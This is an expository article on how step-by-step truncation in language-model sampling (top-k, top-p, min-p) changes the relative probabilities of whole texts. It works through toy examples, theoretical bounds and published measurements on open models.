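# Why step-by-step truncation distorts language-model sampling: top-k, top-p and min-p

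## What do top-k, top-p and min-p do at each step?

Top-k, top-p and min-p sampling are rules for choosing the next token when a language model writes text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary is the set of all its tokens. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the open Pythia models, which have a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and it writes from left to right, one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, based on all the text so far. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, in which p(a | h) is the probability of token a after the text h.

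The model supplies only this list of probabilities, so a separate procedure has to choose a token. Top-k, top-p and min-p all delete the less likely tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and use them to draw a token at random. This is called truncation. The three rules differ only in which tokens they delete.

### Choosing a token without deleting any

The simplest procedure, pure sampling, draws at random from the unmodified list, so a token with probability 0.45 comes up in 45% of draws. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, where each token covers a segment as long as its probability.

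Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always leads to the same text. Beam search is also deterministic, but it keeps a fixed number of partial texts instead of one. At each step, it extends each of them with every possible token and keeps the extensions with the highest overall probability. It usually finds a more probable text than greedy decoding does. Beam search suits machine translation, where the input largely determines the output, but according to Aboulalaâ, conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned it.

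Temperature is an adjustment that comes before the draw. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results:

p_T(a | h) = p(a | h)^(1/T) / (sum of p(b | h)^(1/T) over all tokens b)

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose raw scores are 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged, their probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. At temperature 0.5 they become 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%, and at temperature 2 they become 54.7%, 33.1% and 12.2%. Low temperatures approach greedy decoding, and very high ones approach a uniform draw. No token's probability ever reaches zero, so people usually combine temperature with a rule that deletes tokens.

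### Why drawing one token at a time is not short-sighted

It is tempting to think that any method that picks tokens one by one must be short-sighted. Greedy decoding is. Pure sampling is not, and the reason is the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into next-token probabilities:

p(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Here the last token, xₙ, is a special marker that ends the text. Pure sampling draws x₁ with probability p(x₁), then x₂ with probability p(x₂ | x₁), and so on. The chance of producing a given text is the product of these probabilities, which is exactly the probability the model gives to that text. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister et al., 2022) describes drawing tokens until the end marker appears as "equivalent to sampling entire strings". If a length limit stops the process early, the result is still an exact draw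 of the text's opening.

Suppose a model can begin a text with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A, ten different endings are equally likely, at 0.1 each. After B, one ending has probability 0.9 and another has 0.1. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The most probable text starts with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A beam search that keeps two partial texts would find it. Pure sampling produces each text with its probability under the model, so it writes the most probable text 36% of the time and each of the A texts 6% of the time.

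The sampler doesn't need to look ahead when it draws a token, because the next-token probabilities already account for every possible continuation. The 0.6 for A is the total probability of the ten texts that begin with A, each with probability 0.06, and the 0.4 for B is 0.36 plus 0.04. In general, p(a | h) is the total probability of all texts that begin with h followed by a, divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with h.

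Each token's probability sums over all its possible continuations, but this sum is only accurate if the later steps are left unaltered. If a procedure changes the probabilities at later positions, the earlier ones still sum over continuations with their original probabilities. Sampling becomes short-sighted because of this change, not because it produces one token at a time. Truncation changes the probabilities in this way, and so does any temperature other than 1.

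### The three cut-off rules

Truncating each step has always been justified on practical grounds. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) introduced top-k, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p under the name nucleus sampling, and *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) was the first full paper on min-p. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin trained a model to write 150-word stories from a prompt. Beam search produced short, generic sentences, and unrestricted sampling sometimes produced a very unlikely word. They argued that such a word can spoil what follows because the model never saw mistakes of that sort in training, so they drew each word from the ten most likely candidates.

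All three rules fit one template. At each step a rule picks an allowed set A(h), the tokens it will keep after the text h. The total probability of those tokens, before any rescaling, is the retained mass:

Z(h) = sum of p(a | h) over all tokens a in A(h)

The rule then divides by it:

q(a | h) = p(a | h) / Z(h) if a is in A(h), and 0 otherwise

What remains is to say how each rule picks A(h).

- Top-k keeps the k tokens with the highest probability.
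- Top-p sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the shortest run from the top whose total probability is at least a threshold, such as 0.9. (The threshold is the "p" in the name and has nothing to do with the distribution p(a | h).)
- Min-p finds the probability of the likeliest token, multiplies it by a set fraction, such as 0.1, and keeps every token whose probability is at least that high.

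Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, whose total probability varies from step to step. Top-p keeps as many tokens as it needs to reach a fixed total probability. The last token added usually carries the total past that threshold, and Kempton and Burrell (2025) point out in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* that this overshoot is common. Holtzman and colleagues' formula therefore divides by the actual total, not the threshold. Min-p fixes neither the number of tokens nor their total probability, because its cut-off rises and falls with the probability of the likeliest token.

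Min-p circulated among hobbyists before it reached an academic paper. Nguyen and colleagues credit the idea to Andrew Baker, one of the paper's lead authors, who tested it and shared it with people running open models at home. In November 2023, the user kalomaze (2023) asked Hugging Face to add it to its software in *Min P style sampling*. A cut-off relative to the top token's probability also appeared that year in contrastive decoding, a different method that compares a strong model with a weak one.

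Typical settings vary. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the documentation for its widely used Transformers library, gives defaults of 50 for top-k and 1.0 for top-p, which leaves top-p off. It lists 0.01 to 0.2 as the usual range for min-p and describes that range as about as selective as a top-p of 0.99 to 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a min-p of 0.05 to 0.1. Some commercial models no longer let users choose these settings. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

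### A peaked step and a flat one

The rules behave very differently depending on the shape of the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", one of Aboulalaâ's examples, nearly all the probability is on one token. After "The story begins with", it is spread over many tokens. Suppose that in the peaked case the four most likely tokens have probabilities 0.92, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, with the remaining 0.01 spread over the rest of the vocabulary, and that in the flat case 100 tokens have probability 0.01 each. With k = 3, a top-p threshold of 0.9 and a min-p fraction of 0.1, the results are as follows.

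| Rule | Peaked: tokens kept | Peaked: retained mass Z | Flat: tokens kept | Flat: retained mass Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (3) | 3 | 0.98 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Top-p (0.9) | 1 | 0.92 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Min-p (0.1) | 1 | 0.92 | 100 | 1.00 |

In the peaked case, top-p keeps only the most probable token, because its probability of 0.92 already exceeds 0.9. Min-p also keeps only that token, since its threshold is 0.092. Top-k must keep three tokens, so it includes those at 0.04 and 0.02 whether or not they make sense. In the flat case, the min-p threshold drops to 0.001 and all 100 tokens pass. Top-p keeps 90 of them to reach 0.9. Top-k keeps three and discards 97 equally probable ones. Because all the tokens tie, the choice of which three or which 90 to keep is arbitrary, and Ji and colleagues note that an implementation may break such ties in any way.

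Renormalization multiplies each surviving token's probability by 1/Z. Under top-k, the multiplier is about 1.02 at the peaked step and about 33 at the flat one, so a token that had a 1% chance at the flat step now has a 33% chance. Under top-p, the multipliers are 1.09 at the peaked step and 1.11 at the flat one. Under min-p, they are 1.09 and 1.00, so here min-p gives the larger boost at the peaked step, the opposite of top-k. Holtzman and colleagues noted the contrast between top-k and top-p, writing that top-k's scaling factor "can vary wildly" from step to step.

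Under top-p, the retained mass never falls below the threshold, so at 0.9 no kept token's probability grows by more than about 11%. Top-k guarantees much less. Gareev and colleagues give its minimum retained mass as k divided by the vocabulary size, which is about 0.001 for k = 50 and a Pythia model, though only a perfectly uniform distribution would reach it. Min-p always keeps the most likely token, so its retained mass is at least that token's probability, which can be small.

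Examples from Nguyen and colleagues show that min-p's retained mass varies on a real model, here run at temperature 3, far above the default of 1. In a sentence explaining that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light, the token "light" had a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 and 34.4% at temperature 3. Top-p raised the latter to 38.2%, and min-p raised it to 80.9%. Dividing the probability before truncation by the probability after gives the retained mass, which is 0.90 for top-p and 0.43 for min-p. In a fantasy story, after the words "The battle that ensued", the retained mass is 0.91 for top-p and 0.64 for min-p. Top-p therefore removed about the same share of the probability in both places, while min-p removed 57% in the first and 36% in the second. The extreme temperature exaggerates the gap, but it is hard to see how any rule that ignores the retained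 mass could hold it constant.

### Deleting and rescaling are two operations

Gareev and colleagues separate truncation into two operations, pruning and renormalising, which have different effects.

Deleting tokens determines which texts can occur. A text with even one token outside the allowed set at its position has probability zero, however good the rest of it is. Rescaling determines how much probability each remaining text gets. Within a single step, it preserves the ratios between the surviving tokens. In the peaked example, the first two tokens have probabilities 0.92 and 0.04, a ratio of 23 to 1, which stays the same after top-k rescales them. Rescaling is equivalent to drawing from the original distribution and redrawing at the same position until the token is one that was kept. Some steps need far more redraws than others. At the flat step under top-k, 97 draws in 100 land on deleted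 tokens.

One could instead delete the same tokens, leave the surviving probabilities unchanged at every step, and rescale once at the end over all the texts that remain possible. Gareev and colleagues built samplers that approximate this method so they could compare it with step-by-step rescaling. Both methods allow the same texts but can give them different probabilities, because only the step-by-step method multiplies by a new 1/Z at each position.

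Kempton and Burrell observe that the papers that introduced these rules justify which tokens to keep but not how to redistribute the probability of the deleted ones. Holtzman and colleagues come closest to discussing this when they note that rescaling makes unsuitable tokens likelier if a large k lets them in. They took that as a reason to choose a better allowed set, and kept the rescaling.

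## Why does cutting each step change the odds of whole texts?

Rescaling within one step preserves the ratios between the surviving tokens' probabilities, but a chain of such steps can change which of two texts is more likely. Working out how this happens requires deciding what the odds should have been, and the literature contains at least four conflicting answers.

### Four distributions a sampler might aim for

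The most obvious aim is to sample from p, the model's own distribution over texts. Pure sampling already does this exactly, so someone with this aim should not truncate. Aboulalaâ recommends pure sampling to anyone who wants to study the model itself. People truncate because they distrust the model's small probabilities. Aboulalaâ gives an example in which implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, so pure sampling is practically certain to draw at least one in 500 tokens.

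Someone who distrusts those tokens but otherwise trusts the model would want q*, the distribution that comes from deleting the same tokens and rescaling only once. If one surviving text is three times as likely as another under the model, it is also three times as likely under q*. Kempton and Burrell describe q* as the model's distribution, p, conditioned on the set of surviving texts. They also prove that, among all distributions over those texts, q* maximises the sum of entropy (how spread out the distribution is) and average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gives a text). That sum is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, so by that measure q* is as close to p as a sampler can get while avoiding the deleted texts.

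A third aim is to favour likely texts more strongly than the model does. The power distribution does this by raising the probability of each whole text to a power above one and rescaling once. Zenn and Geiping (2026) point out in *When are likely answers right?* that a token-level temperature can reproduce this distribution only if the rescaling constant is identical at every point the sampler can reach.

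Finally, the aim may be to produce text like human writing. A trained model leaves some probability on every token, including tokens no person would write at that point. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, treat truncation as a way to undo this smoothing and recover the distribution of the training text. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) also uses human text as its reference, and estimates how often truncation excludes the token a human writer chose.

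The derivation below compares truncated sampling with q* because both allow the same texts, so any difference between them must come from the rescaling. Comparing truncated sampling with p, the power distribution or human text would mix the effects of rescaling and deletion.

### The probability of a whole text

We assume a maximum length, so that every text ends. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) notes that without one, truncation can put probability on texts that never end, for instance if the rule deletes the end marker at every step.

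Truncated sampling divides each token's probability by the retained mass, so the probability of a whole text y is a product of fractions p(a | h) / Z(h). By the chain rule the numerators multiply to p(y), so for any text that stays within the allowed sets

q(y) = p(y) / (product of Z along y)

For q*, add up the model's probabilities for all the surviving texts and call the total C. Then

q*(y) = p(y) / C

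The numerators are the same. C is a single number for all texts, whereas the product of Z depends on the route a text takes. Dividing one formula by the other gives the local normalisation distortion:

q(y) / q*(y) = C / (product of Z along y)

A value of 2 means that step-by-step rescaling makes the text twice as likely as it would be if the sampler had kept the model's odds. Kempton and Burrell write the constant as 1/C in their definition, but elsewhere in the paper they write q* as p/C, which puts C on top, as here. Gareev and colleagues also put it on top in their proofs. The choice does not affect Kempton and Burrell's measurements, because they compare pairs of texts and C cancels.

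The formula covers every rule that chooses its allowed set from the text so far. In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) write top-k, top-p, min-p and seven other truncation rules all as cut-offs in the list of tokens sorted by probability. They describe a single rule's distortion as the product of 1/Z along a text, leaving out C, which is the same for every text under that rule.

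Truncated sampling in effect redraws an unwanted token on the spot. Sampling from q* would instead mean throwing away the whole text and starting again from the first token each time an unwanted token came up. With full restarts, texts that pass through a context where the rule deletes a lot of probability become rare, because most attempts to go that way fail. Those failures don't make such texts rarer when only the token is redrawn. Full restarts are also very slow. If a rule kept 90% of the probability at every step, only about one attempt in 38,000 would get through 100 tokens.

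### A language with four symbols

Gareev and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy model that writes two-symbol texts from the alphabet a, b, c, d. The first symbol is a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. After a, the next symbol is a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. After b, each of the four symbols has probability 0.25.

Top-k with k = 2 keeps a and b at the first step and again after a. In both cases they hold all the probability, so Z = 1. After b, the four symbols tie, and the rule keeps a and b and deletes c and d, so Z = 0.5. This removes the texts bc and bd, and the remaining texts have a total probability of C = 0.72 + 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.9.

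| Text | Model, p | Product of Z | Step by step, q | Rescaled once, q* | Distortion, q/q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.8000 | 0.9 |
| ab | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.0889 | 0.9 |
| ba | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0556 | 1.8 |
| bb | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0556 | 1.8 |
| bc | 0.05 | deleted | 0 | 0 | – |
| bd | 0.05 | deleted | 0 | 0 | – |

Under the model, ab is more likely than ba, by 8 to 5. Rescaling once keeps that ratio, but rescaling at each step makes ba more likely than ab, by 10 to 8. This happens because rescaling after b doubles the probabilities of both ba and bb, which preserves the ratio between them, but doesn't double the probability of ab.

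Truncation removes the texts bc and bd, which had a combined probability of 0.10. Step-by-step rescaling gives all of that probability to ba and bb, which also start with b. Rescaling once divides it among all four remaining texts in proportion to their probabilities, so most of it goes to aa.

Tan and colleagues state the general version of this reversal. The divisor at each step depends on the probability of symbols that the text does not contain, so a string with a higher score before rescaling can end up with a lower probability after it. (In their tests on preference-trained models, the step-by-step rules nevertheless came close enough to the global ones to serve the same purpose.)

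The table also shows what C means. In 80% of draws from q, the text begins with a and its product of Z is 1. In the other 20% the product is 0.5. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is C. This holds for any model and any truncation rule, because q(y) times the product of Z along y is just p(y), and summing p(y) over the surviving texts gives C:

C = average of (product of Z along y) over texts y drawn from q

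A text is therefore inflated exactly when its product of Z is below the average over texts the sampler produces. Averaged over texts drawn from q*, the distortion is always 1, so if some texts are inflated, others must be deflated. In principle, one can estimate C by running the ordinary truncated sampler and averaging the products of Z, though on long texts a few rare draws with large products may dominate the average.

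### What the sampler would need to know

The formulas so far describe finished texts. To see which choices go wrong along the way, one needs the survival probability S(h), the chance that pure sampling, continuing from h, stays within the allowed sets to the end. A finished text has S = 1. Earlier values follow by working backwards. Writing ha for the text h followed by the token a,

S(h) = sum of p(a | h) × S(ha) over all tokens a in A(h)

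Before the first token, S equals C. In the four-symbol example, S(a) = 1 because truncation deletes nothing after a, and S(b) = 0.5. S before the first token is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as C.

Now suppose a sampler is drawing from q* and has written h. The surviving texts that begin with h have a total probability of p(h) × S(h) under the model. Those that begin with ha have a total of p(h) × p(a | h) × S(ha). Dividing the second total by the first gives the chance that the next token is a:

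q*(a | h) = p(a | h) × S(ha) / S(h)

Since S(h) is the same for every candidate token, q*(a | h) is proportional to p(a | h) × S(ha). Truncated sampling uses p(a | h) / Z(h), which is proportional to p(a | h) alone, so it treats S(ha) as equal for every allowed token. It is myopic in the sense that it weights each token by its probability but ignores how much the rule will later delete from that token's continuations.

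In the example, truncated sampling picks b at the first step 20% of the time, but under q* the probability of b is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 11%. The rule deletes nothing at the first step, so looking at that step alone would not reveal the problem. The model's 0.2 for b is the total probability of four continuations, and the rule deletes two of them, bc and bd, at the next step. Truncated sampling still includes their probability when it picks b.

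The two distributions agree at h only if S(ha) is the same for every allowed token a, because setting p(a | h) × S(ha) / S(h) equal to p(a | h) / Z(h) gives S(ha) = S(h) / Z(h), which does not depend on a. S(h) / Z(h) is the average of S(ha) over the tokens truncated sampling might pick, so truncated sampling picks a token too often whenever its survival probability S(ha) is below that average. Multiplying the ratios q(a | h) / q*(a | h) along a text cancels every S except the first, which is C, and the last, which is 1, leaving C divided by the product of the Z values, as before.

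Most work on this formula concerns output that must follow a strict format such as JSON. The software masks every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest, just as truncation does. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) derives the lookahead formula for this case from Bayes' rule and identifies it as a Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event. It proves that masking matches true conditioning at a given point only when all allowed tokens have the same survival probability. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same condition and describes ordinary masking as setting the survival factor to one. The derivation also applies to top-k, top-p and min-p, because a text either has every token in its allowed set or doesn't, just as it is either valid JSON or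 not.

Grammars and truncation have different purposes, though. A user who asks for JSON plainly wants the model's distribution given that the output is valid JSON, so q* is the goal. It is much less clear that anyone wants the model's distribution given that every token ranked among the top 50, so for truncation q* is a way of measuring what rescaling does.

Alpay and Senturk also bound the error at a single step. Let Γ be the highest survival probability among the allowed tokens divided by the lowest. The total variation distance between the two next-token distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, is then at most the square root of ½ ln Γ. In the four-symbol example, Γ is 2, so the distance is at most 0.59. The actual distance at the first step is 0.09. The bound is loose here, but it shows that the error is small when all the allowed tokens have similar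 survival probabilities, even if those probabilities are all low, because Γ is then close to 1.

Computing S exactly means summing over every allowed continuation, and with k = 50 and 100 tokens to go there are about 10¹⁷⁰ of them. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes the exact calculation for grammars as generally impractical. Nie and colleagues prove that for general context-free grammars, the kind that can describe nested brackets, it is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems thought to have no efficient solution. S can be approximated, but this takes more computation than ordinary truncation, which needs only the probabilities the model has already computed.

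### Which texts gain

Step-by-step rescaling inflates the odds of texts that pass through contexts where the rule deletes much of the probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example with a large distortion. A model gives equal probability to all 32 strings of five binary digits, and a grammar accepts 17 of them: 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Conditioning on the grammar would give each valid string a probability of 1/17. Masking at each step instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and the other valid strings 1/32 each. The mask allows either opening digit, so half the draws start with 0, and it then deletes the digit 1 at each of the four remaining positions. Each deletion keeps half the probability (Z = 0.5), so the product of Z is 1/16. The grammar accepts a total probability of C = 17/32, and dividing C by that product gives a distortion of 8.5 for 00000.

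Deletions that all texts share don't change their relative odds. In Kempton and Burrell's example, a model continues "The cat sat on" with two more words, and a rule keeps two candidates at each step. At the first step it keeps "a" (0.1) and "the" (0.3) and deletes the other 60% of the probability, a cut that every continuation shares. The relative odds change at the next step, where the allowed words hold 20% of the probability after "a" and 80% after "the". Step-by-step rescaling therefore gives "a fence" a probability of 0.125, against 0.038 under q*. Its distortion is 0.26 / (0.4 × 0.2) = 3.25, while both continuations beginning with "the" have a distortion of 0.26 / (0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.81.

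Distortion therefore depends less on how much a rule deletes than on how unevenly it deletes from step to step. If a rule retained exactly the same share at every step, all texts of a given length would have the same product of Z, and even a severe cut would not distort their relative odds. Top-p would behave like this if it always hit its threshold exactly, but it doesn't. Under top-k, the retained share depends on the shape of the next-token distribution, so texts that pass through flat, open-ended contexts become more likely relative to others. Khanbayov and Kurban make the related point that tuning two rules to retain the same share on average does not make them produce similar texts, because the distance between the rules builds up from gaps at individual steps, which equal averages can hide.

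Step-by-step rescaling raises the odds of longer texts relative to shorter ones, even when every step retains the same share of the probability. If each step retains exactly 90%, the product of Z for a 100-token text is 0.9⁹⁰ times the product for a 10-token text, so rescaling raises the relative odds of the longer text about 13,000-fold. Gareev and colleagues give this as a reason why truncated sampling produces longer texts than q* does. Kempton and Burrell remove the effect by comparing only texts of equal length.

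One of Gareev and colleagues' proofs uses a model for which the two distributions differ greatly. The model writes either the single token a or the token b followed by a run of tokens chosen uniformly from the whole vocabulary. If each opening has probability 0.5, the run is ten tokens long, the vocabulary has 50,432 tokens and k is 50, then top-k retains about 0.001 of the probability at each random position. Under pure sampling, a run would stay within the allowed sets for all ten positions about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so texts beginning with b practically never occur under q*. Step-by-step rescaling still produces b followed by ten arbitrary tokens half the time.

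That case favors q* as the target, but the four-symbol language can also be read in a way that favors q. Suppose people never write c or d after b, and the model gives those symbols probability only because its training smooths everything, but it has the odds between the other symbols right. Then deleting c and d and rescaling at that step restores the human distribution after b exactly. The model's 0.2 probability of opening with b was also correct, and truncated sampling leaves it unchanged. Every next-token distribution now matches the human one, so by the chain rule the distribution over whole texts does too. On this reading, ba should have probability 0.10, as it does under q, and q* is wrong because it lowers the probability of opening with b from 0.20 to 0.11 because of an error the model made one step later.

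Hewitt and colleagues' account of truncation as desmoothing gives this argument some support, although they judge it "very difficult" to derive all of truncation's effects on whole sequences. The argument holds only if the deleted tokens are errors. If people write c or d after b half the time, as the model predicts, the correct probability of ba is 0.05. Truncated sampling doubles this to 0.1, while q* gives 0.056, which is much closer.

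## How large is the distortion at the settings people use?

The four-symbol language and the binary strings are tiny examples, and real models write much longer texts. Gareev and colleagues prove how far apart q and q* can get as texts grow longer. Kempton and Burrell measure the difference between q and q* on models people have used.

### The worst case

Gareev and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log distortion, ln(q(y)/q*(y)), over texts drawn from q, measured in nats. Suppose someone has to guess which of the two samplers wrote a text, starting from even odds. If q wrote it, each nat of divergence typically multiplies the odds in favour of q by e, so they reach about 2.7 to 1 at 1 nat, 7.4 to 1 at 2 nats and 22,000 to 1 at 10 nats.

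One of their theorems puts a ceiling on the divergence, whichever of the two distributions the texts come from:

divergence between q and q* ≤ T × ln(1/Z_min)

T is the maximum length in tokens, and Z_min is the smallest retained mass that the rule permits at any step. The distortion of a text is C divided by the product of Z along it. That product has at most T factors below 1, each at least Z_min, so it lies between Z_min^T and 1. C is an average of such products, so it lies in the same range. The distortion of any text is therefore between Z_min^T and (1/Z_min)^T, and the average logarithm of the distortion is between the logarithms of these limits.

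Top-p keeps at least as much probability mass as its threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, each token adds at most ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats of distortion, so 100 tokens add at most 10.5 nats, or odds of about 38,000 to 1. At 0.95, 100 tokens add at most 5.1 nats, or odds of about 170 to 1.

The upper bound on top-k's distortion is too high to be much of a constraint. With k = 50 and the Pythia vocabulary, the smallest possible retained mass is about 0.001, which allows a distortion of up to 6.9 nats per token, or 692 nats over 100 tokens. The proof works for any rule with a known minimum retained mass, so it also covers min-p. With a fraction of 0.1, min-p deletes only tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, but there could be 50,431 of them. The retained mass could then fall to about 0.0002, lower than the minimum for top-k with k = 50. Gareev and colleagues suggest that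 top-p's higher minimum retained mass may explain why people prefer it with thresholds of 0.8 to 0.95.

Their other theorem shows that the divergence can grow in proportion to T, for some models when the texts come from q and for some when they come from q*. The proof for q uses the model from the previous section that writes either a single token or a long random run. The proof for q* uses a model that repeats the token a. At each step it writes another a with probability x; otherwise it writes b and fills the rest of the text with tokens chosen uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

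For x = 0.9, texts of 100 tokens and top-k with k = 50, the step-by-step sampler writes 100 a's about once in 38,000 attempts, exactly as often as the model does. Under q*, 90% of all texts consist of 100 a's, and nearly all the others are 99 a's followed by a b. An earlier b starts a random stretch in which top-k keeps only 0.001 of the probability at each step, so such texts almost never occur under q*. The divergence is about 10.4 nats and grows by 0.105 with each additional token. Here q* is the distribution that looks broken, so a large divergence between q and q* does not show that q is worse.

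### How much of the change comes from rescaling

Truncated sampling differs from the model's own distribution p because it deletes tokens and because it rescales at each step. The divergence of q from p splits exactly into these two parts:

divergence of q from p = ln(1/C) + [ln C − average of ln(product of Z)]

The average is over texts drawn from q. The term ln(1/C) is the divergence of q* from p, which comes from deleting texts and rescaling once. The term in brackets is the divergence of q from q*, which comes from rescaling step by step instead. In the four-symbol language, the total is 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139 nats, of which deletion contributes ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 and step-by-step rescaling the remaining 0.033.

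C is the average of the products of Z, so the bracket is the logarithm of an average minus the average of the logarithms. This difference is zero when every text has the same product and grows as the products spread out. A rule that retained exactly 90% of the probability at each of 100 steps would put q 10.5 nats away from p, all of it from deletion, because every text would have the same product. The average retained mass largely determines how far truncated sampling moves from the model, and the variation in the products between texts determines how much of that distance comes from the step-by-step rescaling.

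The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence of p from q is infinite, because p gives some probability to texts that q can never produce. Price, Tian and colleagues point out in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) that even a change from k = 20 to k = 30 has this effect, and they recommend total variation distance for comparing two deployments of a model. Comparing q with q* avoids this problem because both allow the same texts.

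### What Kempton and Burrell measured

Kempton and Burrell used Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They prompted it with the word "The" and sampled 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts at each setting. For each pair, they divided one text's distortion by the other's. C cancels, leaving the ratio of the two products of Z.

To compare the rules fairly, the paper starts with k = 5, 50 and 150 and finds the top-p threshold and temperature that give roughly the same average rescaling on this model. It compares temperature sampling with the power distribution with exponent 1/T. The paper reports absolute natural logarithms, which the table converts to factors.

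| Setting | Median log ratio | As a factor | 90th percentile log ratio | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 5 | 9.82 | 18,000 | 25.07 | 77 billion |
| Temperature, 0.86 | 5.97 | 390 | 15.65 | 6.3 million |
| Top-p, 0.65 | 4.58 | 98 | 11.32 | 82,000 |
| Top-k, 50 | 3.26 | 26 | 7.92 | 2,800 |
| Temperature, 0.95 | 2.29 | 9.9 | 5.83 | 340 |
| Top-p, 0.88 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 2.70 | 15 |
| Top-k, 150 | 1.89 | 6.6 | 4.83 | 125 |
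| Temperature, 0.98 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 2.43 | 11 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 2.6 |

With k = 50, step-by-step rescaling changes the relative odds of two texts by a factor of at least 26 in half of all pairs, and by at least 2,800 in a tenth of them. With top-p at 0.95, the median change is a factor of 1.4. In all three groups, top-k distorts most, followed by temperature and then top-p.

A factor of 26 over 100 tokens corresponds to about 3% per token. The distortion is about 10% per token at k = 5 and about 1% at a top-p of 0.88. Readers would not notice a distortion of this size at any one step. Its effect on a whole text depends on whether it consistently favours the same kind of text, such as open-ended passages.

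The same numbers give a rough estimate of the divergence in nats, which can be compared with the theoretical ceiling. If the logarithm of the product of Z is normally distributed across texts with standard deviation s, the part of the divergence that comes from rescaling is s²/2, and the median gap between two texts is about 0.95 × s. For top-p at 0.88, s is about 1, so this part is about half a nat, against a ceiling of 12.8. For k = 50, s is about 3.4, which gives roughly 6 nats, far below a ceiling in the hundreds. This estimate is probably too high, because a normal distribution that wide includes products of Z greater than 1, which cannot occur.

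### Why top-p distorts less than top-k

Kempton and Burrell matched the rules on average retained mass, so a difference in the average cannot explain the gap between top-k and top-p. Two rules can both retain 90% on average if one retains exactly 0.9 at every step and the other retains everything at half the steps and 0.8 at the open-ended half. Suppose one 100-token text has 40 open-ended steps and another has 60. The constant rule leaves their relative probability unchanged. The uneven rule divides the second text's probability by 0.8 twenty more times, which multiplies its probability relative to the first by 1/0.8²⁰, or about 87.

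Top-p is close to the constant rule. At a threshold of 0.88, the retained mass always lies between 0.88 and 1, so a single step can raise one text's probability relative to another's by at most 14%. Top-k has no comparable limit on the boost from a single step.

Top-p's remaining distortion comes from overshooting the threshold. If the retained mass at each step lies between 0.88 and 1, its logarithm has a standard deviation of at most 0.064. Over 100 uncorrelated steps that would add up to at most 0.64, but the measured spread is about 1. The overshoot must therefore be correlated across steps, with some texts staying close to the threshold for most of their length and others regularly exceeding it. One likely reason is that predictable passages, such as lists and stock phrases, come in long stretches. In such a passage the top token alone may hold 99% of the probability, so top-p retains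 0.99 and barely raises the text's probability.

Gareev and colleagues also plotted the product of Z, for texts of up to 512 tokens from the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The products were widely spread at k = 10 and close to uniform at k = 10,000. As in the Llama results, the distortion from top-k fades as k grows, but it fades at values of k well above the ones people use.

### Models that are surer of the next word

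Kempton and Burrell repeated the experiments on two sizes of Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and two of Pythia (1 and 2.8 billion). The matched thresholds and temperatures differed slightly between models, but the results were qualitatively the same.

All five models are small by current standards, and each started from a single word, which is about as open-ended as a prompt can be and so favours large distortions. Kempton and Burrell note that the distortions would be smaller for a model whose next-token distributions have lower entropy, meaning it is more certain of the next token. They also note that people mostly use these sampling methods with closed models such as ChatGPT, which the study did not test.

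Post-training, the further training on instructions, preferences or rewards that turns a text predictor into an assistant, generally makes next-token distributions more peaked. Neither group measured the retained mass of a post-trained model, so the table may not apply directly to today's assistants. As a rough calculation, suppose such a model is certain of nine tokens in ten and behaves like Llama 2 at the tenth. Top-k then removes tokens at only ten steps of a 100-token answer. If the spread of the log products grows with the square root of the number of such steps, the median log ratio at k = 50 falls from 3.26 to about 1.0, a factor of 2.8 instead of 26. But assistants also write much longer texts, and a 1,000-token answer has 100 such steps, which brings the factor back to 26.

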